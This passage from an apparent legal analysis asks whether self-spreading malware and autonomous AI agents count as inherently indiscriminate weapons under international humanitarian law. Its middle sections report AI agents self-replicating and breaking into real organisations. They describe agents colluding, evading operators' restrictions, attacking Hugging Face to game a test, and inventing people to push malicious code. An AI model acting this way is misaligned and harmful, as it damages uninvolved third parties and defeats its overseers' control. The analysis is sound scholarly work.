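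The claim that design alone determines whether a weapon is indiscriminate is weaker, partly because of the Stuxnet evidence. Kaminska and colleagues themselves say that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz because the attackers changed how they delivered it, and choosing whom to infect first is a decision about use. The worm's code had also changed, however, so the comparison is imperfect. Symantec gives a cleaner example. The March and April 2010 versions were almost identical, and the attackers sent both to the same organisation, yet the March version accounted for 69 percent of the roughly 12,000 infections that analysts could trace, far more than the April one. Symantec suggests that the March version may have started in a department with weaker security, but warns that its sample was small and possibly skewed. If its explanation is right, where a worm is released can greatly affect how far it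 spreads, even when its code hardly changes.

The distinction is therefore narrower for worms than for rifles, but it still exists. People decide whether, where and when to release a worm, but may have no further decisions to make. An operator who releases NotPetya in a closed military network makes a different choice from one who releases it through accounting software. Without the distinction, lawyers might condemn a program that its owners reliably confine to military networks, or approve a carefully designed one and ignore its reckless release.

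The proposal that follows from this argument is more useful than the argument itself. Kaminska and colleagues want states to accept a non-binding norm that they should design cyber operations to prevent indiscriminate damage, including damage to data, and review each design before launch. Negligent violations would count as much as intentional ones. After an incident, outside experts could take the malware apart and judge whether its makers had complied. Analysts did this successfully for Stuxnet and NotPetya, though code is better evidence of what a program does than of what its makers intended.

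They propose a new norm partly because they believe that NotPetya fell below the threshold of a use of force and that IHL therefore did not apply to it. That conclusion is doubtful, because the threshold matters for whether an operation can start a war, and Russia and Ukraine were already fighting one. Biller told CyberScoop that there was "no doubt" IHL applied between the two countries. The norm would, however, fill a gap for worms released in peacetime.

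### Has anyone ruled that a worm is a banned weapon?

Governments described NotPetya in terms taken from the law of war, but apparently none said that Russia had broken a rule of that law. When they blamed Russia for the attack, Britain condemned "its indiscriminate design" and the White House called it "a reckless and indiscriminate cyber attack". Bossert went further, saying that malware spreading "recklessly, without bounds" violates "every standard and expectation of proportionality and discrimination". Kaminska and colleagues found in 2021 that no state had formally stated that NotPetya violated international law. Britain had come close in October 2018, when it accused Russian military intelligence of a series of cyber attacks in flagrant violation of international law, but did not say which rules it meant.

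Governments may have had practical reasons to be vague. A state that calls a worm a banned weapon has to explain why, and others can apply that explanation to the state's own programs. Calling the worm "reckless" is less risky for a government that has a weapon like Stuxnet.

The court cases over these attacks have not addressed whether the malware was inherently indiscriminate. The United States charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018 and six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other operations in 2020, but under ordinary criminal law. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court held that an insurance exclusion for "hostile/warlike action" did not release insurers from paying the drug company Merck for its NotPetya losses. Because the court was interpreting an insurance policy, the ruling has almost no bearing on IHL. The International Criminal Court would also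 have difficulty ruling on the point, because its statute makes the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons a crime only if the weapon is on an agreed list, and states have never adopted one. A prosecutor would have to charge an unlawful attack instead.

The ICRC has also been cautious. It held a meeting of cyber security experts in 2018, and Gisel and Olejnik edited the report. The ICRC considers that many of the operations in the report would violate IHL in an armed conflict, but this judgement does not distinguish unlawful weapons from unlawful uses.

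Some states have worried more generally about losing control. In UN talks in 2020, the Netherlands said that cyber operations which run and develop independently are "outside the control of the initiators" once launched, so nobody can ensure they comply with international law. Taken literally, this would count against both Stuxnet and NotPetya. But the Netherlands was commenting on a draft list of threats, not proposing a ban, and the group dropped the reference to automation and autonomy from its consensus report in March 2021.

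## Can AI agents already act and spread beyond their operators' control?

Every copy of NotPetya contained the same instructions, so engineers who took one copy apart could tell what the others would do. An AI agent's model selects each step based on the result of the last, rather than following a fixed list. If one way into a computer fails, the agent can try another that nobody planned. It can also reinterpret its goal, as when an agent told to pass a test attacks the system that marks the test.

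In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call a classic worm's method "encoded logic" and an agent's "generated logic". A classic worm carries a limited set of ways to break in, so it stops spreading once enough owners have fixed those flaws. Fixing a flaw does less to stop an agent, because it closes only one of the routes the agent might try.

### What each needs in order to spread

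A classic worm needs a connection and a computer with the right flaw. It is usually a small program that almost any machine of the right type can run. An agent also needs a large AI model, which is much harder to move. One model tested in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) has about 119 gigabytes of weights, the numbers a model learns in training. It runs on two powerful graphics processors (GPUs) of a kind found mainly in data centres. Smaller models need only one, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent.

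Who can stop an agent depends largely on where its model runs. If the model is on an AI company's servers, the company can cut the agent off. No company can do that to an agent that carries its own copy of the model, but such an agent can only run on computers with suitable GPUs. Guan and colleagues' worm partly avoided this limit by running the model on the few infected machines that had a GPU and having copies on ordinary computers send their requests there.

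### From RepliBench to working copies

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests for the skills an AI model would need to copy itself: obtaining resources and a model's weights, installing the weights on new computers, and keeping the copy running. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A model can reach that level by succeeding in about 7 percent of single attempts (1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.52). RepliBench also tested each skill separately, so it could not show whether a model could complete the whole process.

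Experiments from 2026 have superseded it. Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, told agents to break into a web server, copy a model and the agent software onto it, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success only if the copied model then answered questions. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 percent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 percent. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 percent with GPT-5.4. Both companies have since built stronger models, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

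Both companies' models installed a model from the Qwen family, whose weights anyone can download, because they had no access to their own weights. The installed model was therefore weaker than the agent that installed it. When Qwen models did the whole job themselves, the best succeeded in 33 percent of attempts and the largest in 19 percent. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as the largest did in 77 of 124 runs. Refusals would be a weak safeguard against a state, since anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

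The copies could make further copies, but they succeeded less often. With the largest Qwen model, 9 percent of attempts succeeded at the second step and 6 percent at the third. In a separate demonstration, a smaller Qwen model copied itself from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave one instruction at the start and ended the experiment after the third copy.

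Even modest success rates could produce rapid growth if there were enough targets. If each copy found one suitable server an hour and succeeded 19 percent of the time, the number of copies would double about every four hours. But the researchers gave their agents the address of each target, and each target had a simple flaw and no defences. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right GPUs.

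### An AI worm in a closed network

Guan and colleagues, who work mainly at the University of Toronto, built a worm that had to find its own targets. In each of 15 runs, they released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, modelled on a company's network, and left it alone for seven days. The worm used an unmodified, openly available AI model from 2025 that fits on one GPU.

On average, it took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 percent. In some runs it reached a seventh generation, meaning copies seven steps removed from the original. It also used published security warnings to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training ended.

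The network was easy to infect. The researchers had planted at least one flaw in every machine, and none ran software to detect or resist an intruder. The researchers also provided the first GPUs from outside the network, to stand in for machines infected earlier. The 62 percent result therefore shows that such a worm can work, but not how much of a real company's network it would infect.

Several times, the worm rewrote its own code after an attempt failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. Guan and colleagues had placed the containment outside the virtual machines, where the worm could not change it, and had added a check to stop the program running outside the laboratory. Without such limits, the worm would be hard to shut down because it has no central point of control. If someone cleans only some of the machines, the remaining copies can infect them again.

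Two earlier AI worms, Morris II and ClawWorm, attacked AI systems, whereas the Toronto worm uses a model to attack ordinary computers. Morris II was a piece of text that made AI email assistants pass it on to one another, and ClawWorm spread between AI agents (The Hacker News, 2026). All three worms were research demonstrations, and there seem to be no public reports of an AI worm spreading across the open internet. A well-hidden one could go unnoticed for some time, as Fast16 did.

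### The OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software by running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from each other and from the internet. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

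About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the AI evaluation group METR with a researcher from Redwood Research. They conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI found that agents had run commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to its technical report. The attack did not help the agents, because the scoring system did not make the check they were trying to get around.

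The agents acted beyond what their operators intended, since no human chose Hugging Face as a target. On 5 July, OpenAI shut down the service that agents were using to exchange messages. It later rebuilt the service, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to use it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes some agents that stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. One agent called the attack unauthorised in its written reasoning and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO". Others read the same messages and refused to take part, so even agents with similar instructions did not all behave alike.

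Unlike a worm, the agents spread their access to other systems rather than copies of themselves. They placed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that carried out their commands, but as far as the published accounts show, the AI models themselves stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could therefore end the incident by stopping the test runs and shutting down the models.

OpenAI took a long time to stop the runs. Its staff had noticed some of the earlier activity in late May, and when a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the July intrusion itself, then closed the flaws, replaced stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI began stopping the runs only after another alert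 on 19 July, and linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down every workload using that family of models, but found one more version in use on 29 July.

The independent inquiry is good evidence of what the agents did because it drew on about 1,300 detailed records and more than 70,000 messages and files. But the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to read the material, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information.

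### The Claude models that entered real systems

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, and in September Anthropic added a fourth, from January. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake.

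In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but treated it as part of the exercise and continued. It took login details and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. There is no sign that anyone noticed at the time, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the intrusion.

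The case that most concerned Anthropic involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package in a widely used public programming library. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, before the library's automatic defences removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's network. The model had not selected any of the 15. The package ran on any computer whose owner installed it, much like NotPetya's tampered accounting update, but it was not a worm because it did not copy itself onward. Software can therefore reach victims nobody chose even if it cannot copy itself.

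In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself when it found evidence that the target was real. But when Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the same record, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic concluded that stopping "may have been a lucky outcome".

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. By September it judged instead that the models had been reckless and had misread evidence in ways that let them continue. The models acted against the wrong targets and adapted their methods, but unlike some of the OpenAI agents, they kept to their assigned task. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, and says that in the first three cases Claude did not copy itself out of the test. Anthropic was assessing its own models,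 though METR has since agreed to investigate independently.

Agents have also gone beyond their instructions when a tester gave them internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs in July 2026. Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in ten of them, including nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first alert, but by then the behaviour had been going on for up to three days.

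### Have states used such agents?

The best-known case of suspected state use is a spying operation described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used the company's AI model, Claude, to break into organisations in several countries. The AI did most of the technical work, but people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic could see how the group used Claude, so it is well placed to report what the AI did. The link to China is less certain because Anthropic published no technical data that would let outsiders check it.

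Even if Anthropic is right about China, this was espionage outside any armed conflict, and the agents depended on a company's servers. Anthropic could cut off the group's accounts, which it could not have done if the group had been running its own copy of a model.

There is even less evidence of military use. The ICRC has noted that armed forces are adopting AI tools for cyber operations, but using such a tool is very different from releasing an agent to choose its own targets. No state seems to have acknowledged releasing one, or to have been caught doing it. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since few states admit to any wartime cyber operations. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warned that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents deliberately, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI knows the technology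 well, but it was forecasting such use rather than reporting it.

### Has any system shown all three properties?

| System | Setting | Chose its own targets? | Copied itself? | Adapted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's Qwen agents | Laboratory | No | Yes, as instructed | Yes, in method |
| Toronto worm | Laboratory | Yes, within a closed network | Yes, as designed | Yes, including its own code |
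| OpenAI agents | Real systems | Yes | No known case | Yes, in method and goals |
| Claude models in Anthropic's tests | Real systems | Yes | No known case | Yes, in method |
| Agents in AISI's tests | Real systems | Yes | No known case | Yes, in method |

AI agents have acted and adapted on real systems in ways their operators did not intend. They have copied themselves only in laboratories, where researchers told them to or built them to do it. The Toronto worm is the only one of these systems to act, adapt and copy itself, and no system is publicly known to have done all three outside a laboratory.

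That gap may not last, because the models that broke into real companies are more capable than the one the Toronto worm used. The main technical obstacle is probably the shortage of vulnerable computers with suitable GPUs. A state could avoid it by running the model on its own computers and having the copies send their queries there, as the Toronto researchers did at the start of each run. The state could then stop the agents by switching those computers off, at least until the copies found GPUs of their own.

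## Does a system that adapts or cannot be predicted fail the test?

Engineers cannot list in advance the steps an AI agent will take. If being unpredictable makes a weapon inherently indiscriminate, no state could lawfully use such an agent as a weapon, even against a purely military target. The ICRC has made a similar argument, but about physical weapons.

### The ICRC's argument, step by step

The argument first appeared in October 2025, in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025). An updated edition, dated December 2025 and posted online in March 2026, repeats it almost word for word. It can be set out in five steps:

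1. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as IHL requires.
2. To do either, users must be able to predict the weapon's effects with "a reasonable degree of certainty".
3. Some autonomous weapons are "black boxes", meaning that the people who review or use them cannot understand, predict or explain their output.
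4. Those people therefore cannot direct the weapon or control its effects, and using it is "tantamount to blind firing".
5. The weapon is therefore indiscriminate by nature.

The ICRC is even more worried about weapons that learn after activation, because they may apply force in circumstances and ways that the user did not foresee. It also worries about swarms, groups of weapons that coordinate with each other and may behave in ways that nobody designed. Users can describe a complex swarm's behaviour only in probabilities, and the ICRC finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate its effects. It concludes that such swarms, if based on machine learning, would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature. In a summary added in the later edition, the ICRC says more cautiously that opaque functioning "potentially" makes a weapon indiscriminate. So it does not claim that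 every weapon that learns is already illegal.

The weapons the ICRC has in mind react to something physical that their sensors detect, such as heat or a radar signal. An AI agent in a computer network reads files and other machines' replies, and it attacks by sending commands, so the ICRC's definition does not clearly cover it. The argument can still apply by analogy, because it relies on the general ban on indiscriminate weapons. The problem is worse for software in one respect, because a malfunctioning drone eventually runs out of fuel, but a program can keep running for as long as its host computer has power, and it may copy itself to other computers.

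The ICRC thinks an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, since no human decides anything after that. It therefore links control closely to prediction, because the user must judge beforehand whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and period in which it is active. The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) takes a looser view, in which activating a weapon might not be an attack. A user who cannot recall a program after releasing it has to rely entirely on foresight, unlike one who can watch a weapon and stop it in time.

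### Can users limit what they cannot predict?

An earlier paper, the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), distinguishes between knowing the process by which a system works and knowing the outcome. Suppose a state places an AI agent on a closed network that links only the enemy's air-defence radars and their command computers. Nobody can say which flaw the agent will exploit or which radar will fail first. But everything it can reach is a military objective, so its effects are limited even though its behaviour is unpredictable. (This would not hold if civilian air traffic controllers also relied on those radars.)

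The ICRC partly accepts this point. It wrote in 2019 that limits on a system's task, environment, operating time and area can make its effects more predictable. Schmitt went further in a 2013 reply to Human Rights Watch, which had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He argued that even a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians can be lawful if its range, its programming or a time limit keeps it away from civilians, for example when it is used against tanks in a remote desert. According to SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, the United States similarly accepts some uncertainty about when and where a weapon will apply force, provided that the weapon stays within a programmed target profile and a set area.

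Predicting what a weapon will do is also not enough to control it. WannaCry's code was fixed, and anyone who read it could have predicted that it would encrypt every vulnerable computer it reached. Someone who releases a germ may be able to predict the epidemic quite well. Both weapons still fail the effects test because nothing limits the harm they do.

The ICRC's fourth step therefore needs an extra condition, because unpredictable behaviour leads to uncontrolled effects only if nothing else limits them. The ICRC itself has recently put more emphasis on effects. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports draft wording that would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit.

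However, an outside limit is useful only if the system cannot get around it. A fence around a minefield works partly because mines do not move, whereas OpenAI's test agents found gaps in the restrictions meant to isolate them. A state that defends an unpredictable agent by pointing to its confinement must therefore show that the agent could not escape, which requires a prediction about its behavior. Its users need good reason to believe that the agent cannot do certain things, even if they do not know everything it will do.

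### Can testing replace understanding?

Users may be able to predict a black box's performance without knowing how it works. The ICRC's 2019 paper defines reliability as how often a system fails, and predictability as how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Engineers can measure reliability by running the system many times and counting the failures. Doctors relied on the effects they had seen in many patients when they used aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works.

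The United States relies on this kind of evidence. In one of its examples, a computer assesses whether an object is a military target. A commander could reasonably act on the assessment if the computer had a very low rate of false positives, other intelligence supported the assessment, and the commander made the decision in combat. If a weapon performed "erratically" and hit civilian objects at random, it would appear to be inherently indiscriminate. Both conclusions depend on how well the system performs and require no explanation of its inner workings.

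Human judgement is not fully predictable either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board, because they believed it was descending to attack. Schmitt points out that the ship's computers had correctly shown the aircraft climbing.

The ICRC's wording seems too broad where it equates a weapon that users cannot "understand, predict or explain" with blind firing. Read literally, this would condemn a weapon that hit the right target in thousands of realistic tests, simply because nobody could explain how. Neither the aiming test nor the effects test requires an explanation. Explanations still help reviewers judge whether good test results will carry over to new conditions, and they help investigators after something has gone wrong.

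Tests are weakest at showing how a system will perform in new conditions. An enemy will use decoys and false signals to make the real conditions differ from the tested ones, and the ICRC says that such interference makes autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. The number of trials needed is also a problem. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system makes fewer than one error in 1,000 uses takes about 3,000 realistic trials without an error.

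Errors by AI systems may also be less independent than errors by people. If every copy of an agent runs the same model, and that model mistakes a certain brand of hospital server for a military one, every copy that encounters that brand may repeat the mistake. An average error rate of one in 1,000 could then mean no errors in most operations and hundreds in one. The American approach measures the right thing, but a single average can hide this risk.

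### How much certainty does the law require?

The ICRC accepts that all autonomous weapons will be somewhat unpredictable, and it requires only reasonable certainty. The objection that no weapon is perfectly predictable therefore applies only to a stricter argument than the ICRC's. The ethicist Wendell Wallach wrote in IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that "nothing less than a law of physics is absolutely predictable" and that there are "only degrees of predictability". Schmitt made the same point about malfunctions, which affect weapons "ranging from catapults to computer attack systems".

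Most participants in SIPRI's workshop recognised that IHL sets no standard of predictability, but they disagreed about whether a user must know when and where a weapon will strike, or only the type of target and the general area. SIPRI considers the lack of a standard perhaps the greatest barrier to using unpredictability as a test of whether a weapon is indiscriminate by nature. Some states do not want stricter requirements. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said for the record in September 2026 that references to human judgement and control in the Geneva group's report create no legal standard beyond existing IHL.

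Under the existing rules, effects must be limited "as required" and expected harm must be weighed against anticipated advantage, so a commander needs an honest and well-founded estimate but not a guarantee. The United States compares autonomous weapons to anti-tank mines, which a commander may lawfully lay at a mountain pass without knowing which tank will set one off.

This makes the ICRC's treatment of swarms less convincing than the rest of its argument. A gunner also knows only the probability that a shell will land within a certain distance of the target, and artillery isn't generally considered indiscriminate for that reason. Probabilities are a problem when they are poorly measured or change after measurement. A swarm tested thousands of times in realistic conditions could be more predictable than an old, badly maintained rocket.

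Experts agree more about extreme cases. SIPRI found common ground that "predictably unpredictable" weapons, which users know they cannot direct or limit, would break the ban. Participants gave the example of a weapon that "targets everything that moves".

Workshop participants disagreed about whether a "specific military objective" must be a single object or can be a class of objects, such as enemy tanks, but they agreed that it is narrower than a "goal" or a "mission". This creates a problem for AI agents under the aiming test, because people usually give them a goal. If operators tell an agent only to keep the enemy's air defences offline, and the agent works out what to disable, it is doubtful that they have directed it at a specific military objective. They could avoid this problem by listing the types of equipment the agent may strike, as long as it keeps to the list.

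Unpredictability may also make an attack unlawful without making the weapon unlawful. Several of SIPRI's experts thought that the ban on indiscriminate attacks is the main constraint on autonomous weapons, because so much depends on where and how people use them. According to the ICRC, using a lawful weapon is an indiscriminate attack if users cannot sufficiently predict its effects in the circumstances. An agent could then be lawful to use on the closed radar network and unlawful to use almost everywhere else. But if a state had built an agent for the open internet, using it on the closed network would not make it lawful.

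### What changes when a system adapts after launch?

At least a handful of participants in SIPRI's workshop thought that a weapon that keeps learning during use is indiscriminate by nature, "regardless of how the [autonomous weapon system] is used". They argued that users cannot properly assess a weapon that changes after testing. A few experts replied that learning could make a weapon more reliable if engineers had tested and reviewed this ability beforehand.

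Suppose the enemy starts fitting civilian lorries with transmitters that imitate a military radar. A weapon that cannot learn would attack them every time, but one that learns might use other differences to distinguish the lorries from real radar vehicles. Before launch, engineers could run the learning process thousands of times in simulation, with different decoys, and record what the weapon ended up attacking. The results would be useful evidence as long as the real battlefield resembled the simulations.

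Much depends on what the system can change. The radar jammer that learns which signals work best changes only its method, and a human still chooses the target. An agent that switches from attacking a radar to attacking the power supply has changed its target as well. A power station may be a military objective only because of how the enemy is using it, and most of SIPRI's experts thought such targets would be harder for autonomous weapons to identify. An agent that can remove its own limits on time or area is a more serious problem, because tests done with those limits in place no longer show how it will behave. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Geneva talks, likewise focuses on whether a system can significantly change its "mission parameters" without human intervention.

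The ICRC says a state must carry out a new legal review if learning changes how a weapon selects or engages its targets. A state can do this when engineers update a weapon between missions, but it could hardly do so if the weapon changes every few minutes during an attack.

An AI agent can also adapt while its underlying model stays the same. The Toronto worm rewrote its own code, and some of OpenAI's agents dropped their assigned tasks. Users of such systems face the same difficulty that the ICRC warned about with machine learning, because the system may act in ways that the tests did not cover. This is true even though a state could argue that the warning does not apply when the model does not change.

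In 2013 Schmitt dismissed the idea of autonomous weapons "taking on a life of their own" as "an invention of Hollywood". His view was reasonable given the technology at the time. It is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026, although those involved agents in tests rather than weapons in a war.

### A worked example of spread and adaptation

This example uses invented numbers to show how adaptation can invalidate a test result. A state builds a self-copying AI agent to disable the enemy's radar controllers. In tests, each copy tries to enter four other machines and succeeds 20% of the time, so the average number of new copies it produces, R, is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

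One copy leads to an average of 0.8 copies in the next generation, 0.64 in the one after that, and so on. Because R is below 1, the generations shrink and the total stays finite. Counting the original copy, it is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R) = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5

If the state launches 20 copies, they will reach about 100 machines in total. Suppose the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance on each machine of striking wrongly, for example by disabling a clinic's server it has mistaken for a radar controller. The expected number of wrong strikes is 100 × 1/1,000 = 0.1, or on average one per ten such operations.

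Nobody can predict which machines this agent will reach or how it will get into them, but its likely harm is small, and a lawyer could compare that harm with the advantage of disabling an air-defence system. The number of machines reached will vary by chance. If the number of new copies per machine follows a Poisson distribution, a common model for random counts, the chance of reaching more than 200 machines is about 3 percent.

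As R approaches 1, a fairly small error in measuring it could lead to a large error in predicting the harm. The same 20 copies would reach 200 machines at R = 0.9 and 2,000 at R = 0.99.

If the agent finds a better way into other machines after launch and succeeds with three in ten instead of two, R rises to 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Each generation is then larger than the last, so the sum has no limit and the formula 1/(1 − R) no longer applies. Starting from 20 copies, the agent would reach 100,000 machines, roughly the number Stuxnet infected, after about 37 generations, or a day and a half if each generation takes an hour. At the same error rate, it would make 100 wrong strikes.

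The agent might also get worse at recognising its targets as it adapts. The table shows what happens if its error rate rises to 1 in 100, with and without faster spread.

| What changes after launch | R | Machines reached | Chance of a wrong strike on each | Expected wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Target recognition gets worse | 0.8 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 |
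| Spread gets faster | 1.2 | 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| Both | 1.2 | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

The testers measured the original agent correctly, but their result gives no upper limit on the harm once R has risen above 1. The figure of 100,000 is only the example's cutoff. The total would depend on how many vulnerable machines exist and how quickly other people stop the agent, and its operators control neither. The legal difficulty is that the state could not have known before launch whether to expect no wrong strikes, 100 or 10,000, even though 100 would not necessarily be excessive.

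A laboratory test might also fail to reveal that R is already above 1. Under the same Poisson model, an agent with R = 1.2 that starts from a single copy has about a 69 percent chance of dying out, because the first few copies may all fail to spread by chance. Engineers who released one copy and watched it disappear could wrongly conclude that the agent cannot spread far.

The example assumes that there are always more vulnerable machines to find. In reality, R would fall as the agent infected those machines or their owners fixed the flaws. Adaptation could also reduce R, for instance if the agent learned to copy itself less to avoid detection. And a worm that never adapts can have an R above 1 from the start, as WannaCry evidently did. But before releasing a worm that doesn't adapt, engineers can examine its rules for copying itself, and those rules will stay the same afterwards.

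### Acting, spreading and adapting

A weapon is not indiscriminate by nature just because it selects its own targets. Armed forces already use weapons that do this, and the ICRC wants to restrict many of them without claiming that all are illegal. A weapon that acts on its own but neither spreads nor adapts can fail the aiming test if it often picks the wrong targets. Engineers can measure how often that happens, and the weapon's reach is usually limited.

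Spreading is more dangerous because it can remove the limit on how many objects a mistake affects, but it does not make a weapon unlawful if the code does no legally relevant harm to the civilian machines it passes through. Schmitt's 2013 article gives, as one example of a potentially indiscriminate weapon, an autonomous system that searches for and attacks computer infrastructure shared by soldiers and civilians, using malware likely to spread into the civilian network. He added that the attack would have to cause injury or physical damage. The example is useful evidence because Schmitt strongly opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and thought it very unlikely that any of them would be unlawful in themselves.

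The case for banning a weapon that adapts but stays in one place is weaker than the ICRC suggests, because its users may be able to test the learning process, restrict what the weapon can change, or keep it away from civilians. The ICRC's argument is strongest when the weapon can change what counts as a target or remove its own limits, because users then have little basis for predicting even the range of possible effects.

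Spreading and adapting are the most dangerous pair of properties, because adaptation can make the results of earlier testing irrelevant and spreading can multiply any new mistake. The harm may remain limited, much as it did with Stuxnet, if a fixed check that the system cannot alter still decides which machines it may damage. The strongest case for a ban is therefore against a system that has all three properties and can change both how it spreads and what it strikes, if a state intends to release it where it can reach civilian networks. Its users could not direct it reliably or estimate how far its effects would go, so it would probably fail both tests if the expected harm to civilians was serious enough to count.

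## Do the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons reach software agents?

For more than ten years, states have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss weapons that choose their own targets. In September 2026 their expert group agreed for the first time on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), along with a set of elements for a possible future instrument. An AI agent that attacks computer networks can also choose its own targets, so the group's text might apply to it.

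Neither the group's December 2025 draft nor the description it adopted mentions software. Most software agents probably fall outside the description, mainly because of a phrase about loss of life that the group added late in the talks.

### The description, phrase by phrase

The group adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk! by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes paragraph 25, which describes a LAWS as at least one weapon combined with technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". The phrases "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system" narrow the description.

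The combination must include a weapon, so the dispute over whether code can be one matters here too. If Biller and Schmitt are right that code can never be a weapon, an agent made only of software is not a LAWS. Under the Tallinn Manual's view, the destructive code is the weapon, and the AI model that decides where to use it is a technological component.

The word "conventional" in the treaty's name also makes it unclear whether the treaty covers software. The treaty doesn't define the word, which usually describes weapons that are not nuclear, biological or chemical. One of its protocols bans blinding lasers, so a weapon can count without firing anything solid. But a state that wanted to exclude software could still argue that nobody negotiating the treaty had malware in mind.

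Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which Sari takes to mean that the weapon needs them to work. A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not meet this test, because the battery can fire without it. The chair told delegates that "operating together" has the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because parts of a network can operate together in a loose combination that changes with the circumstances. He is writing about military sensors and launchers, but the looser wording also fits an AI agent spread over many computers, as the Toronto worm was.

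The radar program from the opening case seems to identify, select and engage targets, since its makers chose only a type of controller. The chair addressed this kind of case on 4 September, according to a machine-made United Nations transcript that is not an official record. Paragraph 25 apparently excludes systems that strike only a "specific group of targets". The chair said this means a group the attackers have themselves identified, such as a particular enemy formation. If people name only a category and the system decides which objects in it to strike, the system can still be a LAWS.

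NotPetya is harder to fit into the description because it could not tell one computer from another, so it is doubtful that it "selected" anything. The description is designed for weapons that act, and it can miss a worm that spreads and destroys without choosing targets, even though such a worm is a much clearer example of an indiscriminate weapon.

The chair also said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. A system's intended purpose and primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals based on these criteria but did not adopt them. A program that a company wrote to test its customers' security could therefore count as a LAWS if it had the necessary capabilities.

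This test is hard to apply to AI agents, because what an agent can do depends on the tools and access its operators give it, and partly on what it works out for itself. It is unclear from paragraph 25 whether an agent that carries no destructive code, but could write some, already includes a weapon.

### The requirement of loss of life

The phrase "in a way that results in loss of life" probably excludes more software than any other. The main description in December 2025 did not include it, and neither does a later version by the chair, quoted in Sari (2026), a working paper on how autonomous weapons select targets. On the chair's reading, the test is again whether a system is able to kill, so a system that can kill remains a LAWS even when someone uses it only to destroy equipment.

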